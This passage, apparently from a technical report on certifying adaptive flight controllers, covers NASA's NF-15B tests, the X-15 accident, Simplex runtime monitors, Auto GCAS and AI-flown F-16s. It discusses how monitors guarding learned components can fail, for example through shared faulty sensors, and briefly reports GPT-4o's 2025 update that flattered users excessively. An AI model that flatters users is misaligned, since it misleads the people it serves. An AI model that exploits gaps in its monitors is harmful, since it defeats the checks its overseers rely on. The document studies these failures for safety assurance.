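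|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° | 5.3 dB | 6.3 dB |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° | 3.1 dB | 6.5 dB |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° | 2.5 dB | 4.6 dB |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° | 1.7 dB | 5.0 dB |
| −1.75 | 12.4° | Not flown | 0.6 dB | Not flown |

Without adaptation, the aircraft had enough gain margin for its response to weaken by 46% before it became unstable with the mildest failure, but only 7% with the most severe. NASA had not yet flown the most severe failure with adaptation when Bosworth reported the results in 2008, so the best comparison is at −1.50. There, adaptation raised the phase margin from 17.4 to 46.3 degrees and the gain margin from 1.7 to 5.0 decibels, making the aircraft about as stable as it was with the mildest failure without adaptation.

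The benefit was somewhat smaller than the phase margins suggest, because the adapted controller also reacted faster, so a given delay used up more of the margin. At −1.50, the extra delay the system could tolerate rose from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds.

The weights did not settle, especially after the larger failures. When a pilot repeated the stick movements at −1.50 without resetting the system, the weights kept changing and one reached its limit. This made the aircraft follow the reference model more closely, but the stronger control response reduced the stability margin at high frequencies. Bosworth warns that this could eventually set off vibrations in the airframe. The learning rule received no measurement of stability, so it could not guard against the loss of margin and would have begun to respond only once the aircraft was oscillating.

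Much of this learning had little to do with the simulated damage. Even an undamaged aircraft could not have kept up with the fastest stick movements, but the rule responded to the resulting error as it would to any other. Pilots would not normally move the stick this fast, although Bosworth notes that a gust or a sudden turn to avoid a collision might have a similar effect.

The margins calculated with adaptation are also approximate, because the weights keep changing. Bosworth had to treat the weights as fixed for the calculation, so he used their average during the stick movements, a choice he calls somewhat arbitrary. He repeated part of the analysis with weights from other moments and judged the approximation reasonable.

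### When adaptation made handling worse

In 2006, before the larger canard failures, NASA engineers simulated a different kind of damage by locking the left stabilator, one of the two moving tail surfaces that provide most of the aircraft's pitch and roll control. With it locked, pulling the stick back produced half the expected pitching force and a strong roll.

In *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes describe tests with the stabilator locked in three different positions. Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, on which 1 is best and 10 is worst. They generally reported better pitch response with adaptation, but one pilot also ran into a pilot-induced oscillation in roll, in which his corrections fell out of step with the aircraft and kept it rocking.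 For two of the stabilator positions, he rated precise control in roll at 7 with adaptation, while his overall ratings for the same task without adaptation had been 4 and 3.

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the problem on one of these flights mainly to a single weight, which fed rolling motion into the pitch controls. In their model, a larger value for a second weight would have restored a normal roll response. The learning rule did not make this change because every relevant roll error fell inside the dead zone. A smaller dead zone would have let the system correct itself, but would also have made it more likely to learn from harmless errors.

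The pilots were adapting as well. One of them, flying without the network, rated the first stabilator failure 6 for large corrections and 5 for precise flying. On a later flight he rated the same failure 3 for both. This left less room for the network to improve the ratings, and it makes ratings from different flights hard to compare.

*Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, by Bomben, Smolka and colleagues, is the test pilots' and engineers' account of the 2006 flights. They found that the adaptive system did not worsen handling when nothing had failed, and that sensor noise did not disrupt its learning. But the system needed a lot of tuning, which they say "contradicts the promise of robustness for the unforeseen failure". This is a serious criticism, because coping with unforeseen failures is the main reason to use adaptive control.

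NASA then redesigned the controller. Burken and colleagues explain that one of the network's inputs came from the same error that drove the learning. The two usually had the same sign, so the weight on that input tended to grow in one direction. Delays made this worse:

1. The aircraft responded late, which looked like an error.
2. The weight grew, although no weight could remove the delay.
3. The stronger response made the aircraft oscillate.
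4. The oscillation created more error, so the weight grew faster.

This could continue even after the pilot had stopped moving the stick. The new design removed that input and used a single dead zone for each axis of motion. It slowed learning during aggressive manoeuvres by replacing G with

G / (1 + BᵀRB),

where B is now the list of all the inputs and R sets how strongly large inputs slow the learning. It also shrank every weight slightly at each step. If each step kept 99.9% of a weight, for example, a weight that the system no longer needed would halve in about nine seconds.

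With the left stabilator locked, the largest roll-rate error in one manoeuvre was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation and about the same or worse with the old version. The new version cut it to 7. Average pilot ratings for precise formation flying were 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old version and 3 with the new one.

These results show that adaptation can help with a locked control surface, but the averages come from few ratings, and pilots cannot repeat their stick movements exactly. NASA also knew which failure had caused trouble before it redesigned the controller, so the flights are weaker evidence about untested failures. Engineers, not the system, fixed the oscillation problem by studying the flight data and changing the learning rule.

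### The X-15 accident and adaptive munitions

An earlier adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, contributed to a fatal accident. It flew on the third X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that could reach the edge of space. The controller had to move the control surfaces a long way to have any effect in thin air, but the same movements could tear the aircraft apart in dense air. The MH-96 therefore adjusted the strength of its response, or gain, automatically. It raised the gain until it detected the small oscillation that appears near the edge of instability, then held the gain around that level. This worked well on dozens of flights.

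On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew this aircraft to 266,000 feet. According to NASA's accounts of the accident, an electrical disturbance during the climb degraded the controls and added to his workload. The aircraft drifted off its heading and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. Adams came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive but still high enough to recover. The MH-96 then began a limit cycle, an oscillation that the control system keeps going. The oscillation stopped the MH-96 from lowering the gain as the air became denser. The pitching grew more violent until the aircraft broke up at around 65,000 feet, killing Adams.

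The accident board attributed the original loss of control to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, but the adaptive controller probably prevented Adams from recovering. The MH-96 adapted in a much simpler way than the NF-15B's controller, and its designers had no mathematical proof that it would remain stable, so the crash is limited evidence against later designs. It does show that a long record of successful flights can reveal little about how an adaptive controller will behave after an upset. Burken and colleagues say that the crash reduced research into adaptive control.

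Adaptive control later reached weapons in production. Wilkinson and colleagues report that Boeing used it for the Joint Direct Attack Munition (JDAM), a kit that turns an unguided bomb into a guided one. An adaptive autopilot suits this weapon because the same kit has to steer bombs of different sizes and shapes, and learning can compensate for errors in the designers' aerodynamic data.

A guided bomb is also an easier case than a piloted aircraft, although it can still hit the wrong building if its autopilot learns badly. It has no pilot whose corrections can fall out of step with the controller, and its short flight gives the weights little time to drift. Each bomb also starts afresh, without errors learned on earlier flights. Success with such weapons is only modest evidence that an adaptive controller would be safe on an aircraft that carries people and flies for thousands of hours.

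### Why adaptation strains certification

An adaptive controller makes it hard to predict and verify behaviour before operation, as safety assurance normally requires.

Adaptive systems are hard to test exhaustively, partly because they can learn so many different settings. The NF-15B's 2006 networks had 23 weights between them. Testing only 10 values of each weight would mean 10²³ combinations, which would take about three trillion years at a thousand tests a second. Many combinations would never occur in flight, but nobody has a complete list of those that could.

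Wilkinson and colleagues point out that testers may also not know what result to expect. After a controller has been learning for an hour, its correct response to a gust depends on weights that testers could not have predicted. They can record the response but have nothing to compare it with unless they have written a requirement that applies to every set of weights the controller might learn.

The code that does the learning is a different matter. It is ordinary software that stays the same throughout the flight, so much of DO-178C still works for it. For a rule like the NF-15B's, the position would be roughly this:

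| DO-178C activity | For the learning code | For the values it learns |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing code to requirements | Works, because engineers can write the learning rule as a requirement | No requirement states what each weight should be |
| Tests with expected results | Work, because testers can set the weight, input and error and calculate the next weight | Testers cannot predict which weights a flight will produce |
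| Structural coverage | Works for the branches that apply dead zones and weight limits | Does not measure how many combinations of weights the tests have tried |
| Checks on running time and memory | Work if the network has a fixed size | Do not show whether the controller learns in time to save the aircraft |

Level A approval of the code could therefore show that the computer applies the learning rule correctly, but not that the rule keeps the aircraft under control. A frozen neural network has a similar problem, because its code can be correct while its weights are wrong, but testers can at least examine the weights it will use in flight.

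Wilkinson and colleagues propose dealing with this at the level of the whole system, before anyone applies DO-178C. Engineers would first set safety requirements for the adaptation and support them with mathematical proof and simulation as well as testing. The team worked through an example of a flight controller that adapts only after a trigger such as a failure, and set five objectives for it:

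- The learning must be stable and must settle on a solution.
- Monitors must check in flight that this remains true.
- The adaptive part must take control only when appropriate.
- Switching it on or off must not jolt the aircraft dangerously.
- It must not learn from noise or drift away from a good solution.

The NF-15B shows how hard it is to meet these objectives together. Its weights did not always settle, so it would have trouble meeting the first. Its dead zones helped with the last, but they also blocked the change that would have stopped the roll oscillation. Wilkinson and colleagues also want each learned value to stay within a range that engineers can verify. The NF-15B had such limits, but Bosworth and Williams-Hayes suspect that one limit prevented better pitch control. A narrow range is easier to verify, but it limits how much damage the controller can handle.

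Some designs may make the proof easier. Wilkinson and colleagues point to L1 adaptive control, which separates the speed of learning from the controller's stability. In many older designs, faster learning makes the system less stable. According to their report, designers using L1 can speed up learning as far as the hardware allows without losing the guarantee of stability. The guarantee still depends on how well the designers' equations describe the damaged aircraft.

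Wilkinson and colleagues did not finish analyzing how each DO-178C objective applies to the example. They also wanted a way to group learned states into classes that engineers could check one at a time, and a measure of how completely the checks cover those states, but neither was known in 2016. They add that when an adaptive controller has taken over because the fixed one can no longer fly the aircraft, there may be no safe backup to return to.

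### Deep networks that learn in use

The NF-15B's pitch network had only seven weights, and its output was a weighted sum. The stability proof above depends on this simplicity, because the mistake in the weight enters the equation as (a − W)x. In a deep network, weights in one layer multiply the results of weights in earlier layers, so the terms no longer cancel in the same way. Control theorists have proved stability for some deep controllers under extra assumptions, but only for tasks such as following a reference model, where sensors can measure the error. There appears to be no comparable theorem for a network that keeps learning to recognise vehicles from camera images.

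Such a network also has much poorer feedback. A flight controller can measure its error within a fraction of a second, but a vehicle detector has no sensor that shows when it has missed a tank. If it trains on its own answers as though they were correct, it may become more confident in its mistakes. For example, a detector that overlooks vehicles under striped camouflage nets would label those images as empty ground and learn to overlook such vehicles more consistently. An enemy who understood this could deliberately show it misleading scenes. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that even with accurate feedback, noise can prevent a network from settling, and a network that adds neurons as it learns may outgrow its computer.

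People can supply the feedback instead, but they may reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a language model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users excessively. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check. OpenAI had made the change between releases, so it could restore the earlier version. If each copy of a system learns separately in the field, there may be no recent, checked version to restore.

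Deep networks can also lose old abilities while learning new ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a network has a single weight w, its error on desert images is (w − 1)², and its error on snow images is (w − 3)². After training on desert images, w is 1. If the network then trains only on snow images, w moves to 3 and the error on desert images rises from 0 to 4. A large network may have room for both skills, but training only on snow images does not penalize errors on desert images. Engineers can mix old images into the new training, though this requires storing them and knowing which old skills still matter.

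Forgetting matters much less for a flight controller like the NF-15B's than for a vehicle detector. The controller needs to fit only the aircraft it is flying now, and it can relearn quickly if conditions change. A detector may go months without encountering a rare kind of vehicle, and may forget how to recognise it in that time.

Recent language models have the same problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material from new passages and then update its weights. Its accuracy on questions about a passage it could no longer see rose from about 33% to 47%. But as it learned one passage after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined.

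How a network learns affects how much it forgets. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal compared reinforcement learning with training on supplied answers. When both methods performed similarly on a new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. Forgetting closely tracked how far the model's answers on the new task had moved from its original ones. Engineers could measure that shift to detect forgetting early without retesting every old skill, but an average measure would not show which skills the model had lost.

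A network that learns for long enough may also become worse at learning. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to distinguish two kinds of image. In one set-up, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a network with no hidden layers could achieve. The researchers largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a small share of little-used neurons. A short test of an adaptive system could miss this deterioration.

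Letting only a small part of the network learn in use can avoid many of these problems. In *Neural-Fly* (2022), Michael O'Connell, Guanya Shi and colleagues at Caltech trained a deep network on 12 minutes of drone flight data to capture how wind affects the aircraft, then froze it. In flight, the drone adjusted only the numbers used to combine the network's outputs, much as the NF-15B adjusted its weighted sum. This allowed the researchers to prove that the tracking error would shrink to within a bound. In tests, the drone flew accurately in winds of up to 12.1 metres per second, stronger than any in its training data. The drone could adapt only by recombining patterns the network had already learned, so this approach works best when the designers know roughly what kind of change to expect.

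## Placing a learned component under a verified monitor

Neural-Fly and the weight limits on NASA's NF-15B restrict what a controller can learn. Engineers can also leave the learning unrestricted and restrict what the aircraft does, by putting a simple, verified monitor over the learned component. The monitor hands control to a simple, verified fallback before the aircraft gets into a state it cannot recover from. This method, called runtime assurance, works for both frozen and adaptive controllers because the guarantee comes from parts that do not change.

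### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). It has four parts:

- An untrusted controller does the job in normal conditions. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to verify it.
- A trusted fallback can keep the system safe, though it may do little else.
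- A monitor compares the system's state with the limits of what the fallback can handle.
- A switching rule gives the fallback control while it can still recover.

Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other is slow but proven correct. The fast program runs first and may only rearrange the items. A third, verified program then checks whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list, so the final answer is always correct, however many bugs the fast program has.

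Flight control is harder because engineers often cannot tell whether a single command is correct. Sha's solution is to check where each command would lead and reject any that might take the aircraft outside the region where the fallback can stabilise it. The system accepts all other commands, including clumsy or wasteful ones.

Sha uses the Boeing 777 as a real-world example. Its normal flight controller is complex and gives the best performance, while its secondary controller uses rules developed for the Boeing 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range that the older rules can stabilise. Sha also describes an autopilot certified to Level A that takes steering commands from a guidance system certified only to Level C. This matters for learned components because the draft standard ARP6983 stops at Level C.

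The fallback can be much simpler than the controller it replaces, an asymmetry that *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls fundamental to Simplex. When a learned controller is flying a dogfight, for example, the fallback might only have to level the wings and climb.

### The recoverable set

An aircraft 50 metres above the ground in a steep dive has not crashed yet, but no controller can save it. The monitor therefore has to watch for the edge of the recoverable set, meaning all the states from which the fallback can keep the aircraft safe. Write φ(t, x) for the aircraft's state t seconds after the fallback takes over in state x. The recoverable set is

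S = {x : φ(t, x) is safe for every t ≥ 0}.

Suppose the monitor checks the aircraft every ε seconds, and handing over control takes d seconds. The switching rule leaves the untrusted controller in charge only if the aircraft cannot leave S in the next ε + d seconds, whatever that controller does.

This rule is enough to keep the aircraft safe. If a check passes, the aircraft will still be in S at the next check. If that check fails, the handover starts and takes d seconds. The fallback then takes over only ε + d seconds after the last successful check, so the aircraft is still in S. The argument holds however the untrusted controller chooses its commands, whether it is a neural network, a pilot or a random number generator.

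A monitor must look further ahead if its calculations take time. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, consider a monitor that observes the system every ε seconds and finishes each check before the next observation. To leave h seconds for an emergency response, it must look 2ε + h seconds ahead. If it observes the system every 0.1 seconds and the response takes 3 seconds, it must look 3.2 seconds ahead.

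Engineers must verify that the fallback works throughout S, that the monitor estimates S correctly or cautiously, and that the switch acts in time. They must also show that faults in the untrusted controller cannot corrupt the verified parts or use up their computing time. A verified kernel such as seL4 can help with this. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) explains that engineers have to design the switching rule for each use, so there is no universal monitor to buy.

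Even simple monitoring code can contain mistakes. NASA uses a tool called Copilot, unrelated to the AI assistants of that name, to turn a monitor's specification into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes a second tool, built in just under a year, that proves whether the code matches the specification. It cannot show that the specification describes the right limits. The tool exposed several bugs in Copilot, which Copilot's developers have fixed. For example, the generated code for a function that returns the sign of a number gave 1 for an input of 0, when it should have given 0.

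Engineers do not have to verify the learned controller's weights, training data or learning rule. They can retrain it every week and keep all their evidence about the monitor and the fallback. But the learned controller still affects safety, because its behavior determines how often the fallback has to take over. Suppose the fallback fails in one takeover out of 10,000. If it has to take over once every 100 hours, the whole system fails about once in a million hours. If the controller is retrained and the fallback then has to take over every hour, the system fails about once in 10,000 hours, although the verified parts are the same. Takeovers are common enough to count. By the zero-failure bound, 300 hours without one are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that they happen less than once in 100 hours.

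### A ground-collision example

Suppose a learned controller is flying a jet at 200 metres per second in a 30-degree dive over flat ground. The fallback needs one second to take control, then pulls the nose up along a circular path with a radius of 1,000 metres, which takes about 5 g.

During that second, the aircraft loses

200 × sin 30° = 100 metres.

During the pull-up, it loses another

1,000 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 134 metres.

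The monitor must therefore act while the aircraft is more than 234 metres above the ground. For speed v, dive angle θ, delay d, pull-up radius r and a safety buffer b, the general rule is to act at a height of

H = vd sin θ + r(1 − cos θ) + b.

The buffer covers errors in the measured height, the terrain map and the strength of the pull-up. A larger buffer prevents more crashes but also interrupts more dives that would have ended safely. As an invented example, suppose the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 metres. Suppose also that the learned controller is practising attacks and normally starts its own pull-up at an average height of 400 metres, with a standard deviation of 50 metres.

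| Buffer | Monitor acts at | Necessary rescues that hit the ground | Safe dives interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 234 m | 50% | 0.05% |
| 60 m | 294 m | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 90 m | 324 m | 0.1% | 6% |
| 120 m | 354 m | 0.003% | 18% |

With a 120-metre buffer, the rescue almost never fails, but the controller cannot complete nearly one in five attacks. If engineers halve the measurement errors, a 60-metre buffer gives the same protection as the 120-metre buffer did before and interrupts only 1.7% of safe dives.

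The calculation also assumes that the dive stays at 30 degrees during the one-second delay. If an untrusted controller steepens it to 40 degrees in that second, the aircraft needs about 349 metres instead of 234, and a buffer of 90 metres is too small. Engineers could enlarge the buffer, shorten the delay or add a limiter that stops the controller from lowering the nose so quickly.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

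The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has used a monitor-and-fallback design on US Air Force F-16s since late 2014. Its untrusted controller is the pilot, who may be distracted, disoriented or unconscious. Auto GCAS has no learned component to guard, so its record is evidence for that design but not for learned flight control.

The FAA VAIL project's *GCAS Introduction* divides a ground collision avoidance system into a monitor that predicts whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground and a controller that flies the escape maneuver. According to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's maker, Lockheed Martin, the aircraft rolls to wings-level and then pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override the maneuver.

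The Air Force's Air Combat Command lists a requirement that the system activate only when it has to. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* explains why avoiding nuisance activations ranks above recovering the aircraft. A pilot who distrusts the system may switch it off, and an unexpected 5 g pull during an attack is itself dangerous. Lyons, Ho and colleagues' study of pilots' trust in the system also covers its "nuisance budget".

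Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, describes a rescue in which a student F-16 pilot lost consciousness. The aircraft was in a 55-degree dive when it passed 10,800 feet at 613 knots. Less than two seconds later, at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, Auto GCAS began the recovery. With the same strength of pull and one-second delay as in the example above, an aircraft in this dive would need about 1,470 metres (4,800 feet) to level out. A height limit suited to the gentler dive would have been far too low here, so the monitor has to account for speed and angle.

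The number of confirmed Auto-GCAS rescues has grown slowly. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported the fourth. In *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, the Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both totals are undated and probably come from different times.

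These rescues are convincing because an unconscious pilot could hardly have pulled up. But a list of rescues leaves out any failures, so it cannot give a success rate. Even 12 rescues with no failures would show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 78% of the time. AFRL's claim that it can prevent 98% of these crashes must therefore rest on other evidence. The FAA VAIL project reports that F-16 deaths from flying into the ground have fallen to zero since installation, presumably on aircraft that carry the system. This is better evidence because the figure would include any deaths from failed rescues.

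The F-35 has had the system since 2019, and the US Navy will begin installing it on two more types of jet, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Learned agents on the X-62A and VENOM F-16s

The US Air Force has used a similar arrangement to let learned controllers fly a fighter. The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School has used for more than two decades to test new flight controls. Its "safety trips", which date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, The Air Current reports. When the aircraft gets close to one, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot.

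The Air Force and DARPA installed AI on the aircraft in late 2022 without changing this core system. By DARPA's count, the aircraft made 21 test flights with AI between December 2022 and September 2023, when the AI fought a mock dogfight against a human pilot in another F-16. Over those flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The conventional process would have required extensive new verification before each flight, but engineers could change the AI quickly because they left the safety trips alone.

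Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, flew as a safety pilot in the programme. He told The Air Current that after a trip, "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. He also said that all of these flights had counted as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than ordinary F-16 flying. The 21 flights could not have shown this by themselves, because 21 flights without an accident rule out only accident rates above about one in seven flights, at 95% confidence. Gray's assessment depends mainly on the much longer record of the safety trips and on the pilot in the cockpit.

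The X-62A is also an easier case than an uncrewed aircraft because it carries a safety pilot. The automatic part of the fallback only has to steady the aircraft until the pilot takes over. On an uncrewed fighter, it would also have to decide where to go next and perhaps bring the aircraft home.

Later tests have given the AI harder tasks. *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the X-62A has used infrared sensor data to guide itself into position to intercept a T-38 training jet. The Air Force is also fitting ordinary F-16s with an autonomy kit under a programme called VENOM. The first aircraft arrived at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in April 2024. Defense Daily's *USAF F-16 VENOM Aircraft To Enter DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements Program* reports that one of these F-16s has begun another set of tests with DARPA, after flights at Eglin with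 a "human on the loop", which the Air Force has explained as a pilot who stays involved and can start or stop particular algorithms. VENOM's main advantage is that it provides more aircraft, since there is only one X-62A.

### Guarding a component or making it trustworthy

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) generalise the reasoning behind these designs in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. They contrast two ways to assure a system that contains AI. Under what they call the trustworthiness perspective, engineers carefully train, test and internally restrict the learned component, then claim that it is safe. Under the dependability perspective, engineers assume that the learned component will sometimes fail and put simpler components around it to prevent harm.

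Bloomfield and Rushby favour guarding because testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates, and nobody understands large neural networks well enough to make up for that. That leaves checking the network's behaviour in the situations it actually encounters, which is a much smaller task than proving that it behaves well in every situation it might encounter.

A very simple guard can also support an unusually strong claim. Suppose the learned controller gets into danger on a fraction q of flights, and there is a probability f that the guard contains any fault at all. An accident requires both, so even if a faulty guard failed every time,

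P(accident on a flight) ≤ q × f.

If q and f are both one in 1,000, the risk is at most one in a million per flight. Multiplying them is reasonable here because whether the guard has a fault doesn't depend on which flights are difficult for the controller. Bloomfield and Rushby call the same multiplication simplistic for two neural networks, which, like separately written programs, may fail on the same inputs.

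So it matters whether the guard itself depends on AI. An "assuredly guarded" system has a guard that uses no AI, such as a conventional navigation system that keeps an AI-controlled drone inside a permitted area. An "unassuredly guarded" system has a guard that needs AI to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car's guard may contain verified rules about braking distances, but if it relies on a neural network to detect pedestrians, it will not brake for one the network misses.

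Guards without AI can be crude. A self-driving car might recognise a cardboard box ahead and prepare to drive over it, while a simple radar guard would detect an obstruction and brake hard. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a middle layer, as in nuclear power stations, where one system runs the plant, another steers it back when it strays, and a third shuts it down if both fail. In the car, a second AI system could notice the obstruction early and change lanes. Nobody could fully assure this layer, but it would make emergency braking rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

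They also recommend changing the task so that a simple guard becomes possible. For example, a driverless shuttle on a fenced track does not need to recognise pedestrians. This is often good advice for civilian projects, but armed forces are less free to follow it because an enemy will not stay out of the area where the system operates.

Bloomfield and Rushby regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and accept that many systems need both, so they do not reject work on the learned component. Better training also means the monitor has to intervene less often. Their case is strongest where a mistake means hitting or crossing a physical boundary, such as the ground or the edge of a permitted area, and an ordinary sensor can measure the distance to it.

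### Tasks without a safe fallback

Auto GCAS works partly because the air above an aircraft is usually empty. Few other tasks have such a dependable fallback. If a driverless car stops on a motorway, another vehicle may hit it. An air-defence system that holds fire may spare a friendly aircraft, but it may also let a missile through.

A manoeuvre that is normally safe can also cause harm. In San Francisco in 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under a driverless taxi run by Cruise. According to the review that Cruise commissioned, the taxi stopped, misjudged the type of collision, and then tried to pull over, which was its standard way of reaching a safe state. As it did so, it dragged the woman about 20 feet.

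Damage to an aircraft causes a deeper problem because it changes what the fallback can do. Suppose the jet in the earlier example can pull only 3 g after a hit. Its pull-up radius roughly doubles to 2,000 metres, and it needs about 368 metres to recover instead of 234. A monitor that still uses the old figures will act too late, even with a buffer of 120 metres.

Rushby's *Certification for Adaptive Controls* considers whether Simplex could make adaptive flight control certifiable, and finds the approach attractive for an undamaged aircraft. A conventional controller may need as many as 30 sets of settings for different speeds and weights, and engineers have to certify each one. If an adaptive controller did the everyday flying, the conventional controller would need fewer sets, because it would only have to keep the flight safe, not comfortable or efficient.

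If the aircraft is damaged, however, the certified controller may no longer work. The system would then have to remove the limits on the adaptive controller as a last resort. Rushby believes that nobody could certify an automatic switch for this and that pilots would never use a manual one. It is also nearly impossible to list in advance the kinds of damage the aircraft should survive. Simplex therefore helps least with the unforeseen damage that adaptive control is meant to handle.

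Even where a safe fallback exists, using it may ruin the mission. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most such monitors check for immediate dangers such as collisions, not whether the vehicle can still complete its route within its remaining budget. For example, a drone that climbs to avoid every hill may run out of fuel before it reaches home.

### When the monitor shares the faulty sensor

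A monitor can be free of bugs and still fail if its information is wrong. In the ground-collision example with a 60-metre buffer, the monitor acts at an indicated height of 294 metres. If the reading is 150 metres too high, the aircraft is actually at 144 metres, which is 90 metres less than it needs. If the learned controller uses the same reading, the error that keeps the monitor from intervening may also be causing the controller to dive towards the ground.

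Auto GCAS relies on GPS and a digital terrain database, according to AFRL. It also needs other equipment on the aircraft. After a Taiwanese F-16V without the system crashed into the sea in January 2026, many people asked whether Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot. Huang Yang-te, a former F-16 instructor, warned against assuming so, because the system takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot act if that computer has failed (NOWnews, *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026).

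Engineers can give the monitor its own sensor, such as a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly. But when two sensors disagree, the monitor cannot determine which one is wrong. The cautious choice is to use the lower height, although this causes more needless pull-ups. Under this rule, an enemy who can make one sensor read too low may also be able to force an aircraft to climb into view of air-defence radars.

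Learned perception makes errors of this kind more likely. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from vehicle to "other" to bicycle to unknown, and never correctly predicted her path. A monitor that checked the car's planned path against the same perception output would also have lacked a reliable prediction of her movement.

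Researchers are trying to extend Simplex to perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) argues that duplicating a learned component is weak protection because the copies can share design faults. It favours combining different algorithms or sensor types. A simple laser-ranging check might detect an object in the road without identifying it. This is a promising way to avoid collisions, since a car should usually avoid a solid object whatever it is.

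### Why target identification has no simple boundary

A weapon often needs to identify an object. Height, speed and dive angle separate recoverable states from unrecoverable ones, but no comparable set of measurements separates a soldier from a farmer. Sha's other method, checking the finished answer, does not work either, because checking that a vehicle is a tank is as hard as recognising one. That method suits tasks like sorting, where it is much easier to check that a list is in order than to sort it.

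The network's own confidence score cannot fill the gap. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can be confidently wrong about conditions it has never encountered, and that its estimate of its own reliability has the same blind spots as its other outputs. Their company has a commercial interest in this argument because it builds systems with independent checks, but the point holds for any detector that has never encountered a particular kind of camouflage.

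Suppose engineers require a second network to agree before a weapon can fire. If each network mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones, and their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about one civilian vehicle in 10,000. But if half of the first network's mistakes involve vehicles that also fool the second, both will be wrong about one in 200, 50 times as many. The requirement would also stop the weapon from firing at any real target that either network missed.

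A conventional monitor can still enforce limits around the decision. It can block a weapon release outside a permitted area or after a set time, and in many attacks holding fire is a safe fallback for bystanders. Air defence is harder. A monitor could forbid shots into a corridor reserved for returning aircraft, which might have protected the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003, but an enemy who discovered the corridor could send missiles along it.

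A person can provide the missing check, subject to whatever rules an armed force sets for human judgement. How much this adds depends on what information that person has. Someone with a second source, such as a report from troops near the target, may catch a mistake that the network cannot. The Patriot crew in 2003 had almost no such information.

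## Updating an approved system when conditions change

A monitor can limit the harm from a learned component's mistakes, but it cannot stop the component from making more of them. A frozen model stays as engineers tested it, so it can lose accuracy as cameras wear out, units move to new terrain and enemies find new ways to hide. Retraining can restore that accuracy, but conditions may change again before anyone has tested and approved the new version.

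### How much accuracy a frozen model can lose

Distribution shift is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a model and the data it receives in use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes several kinds. Let x be an image and y its correct label. In a covariate shift, the mix of images, p(x), changes, but the correct label for any image, p(y|x), does not. This happens when a camera starts to blur or an army moves from desert to forest. In a label shift, the mix of labels, p(y), changes but each kind of object looks the same, perhaps because the enemy is sending more lorries and fewer tanks. The enemy may also field a vehicle that fits none of the model's labels.

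Retraining is the wrong remedy for some shifts. A blurred camera needs repair. If one software module uses Celsius and the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit, somebody has to correct the code.

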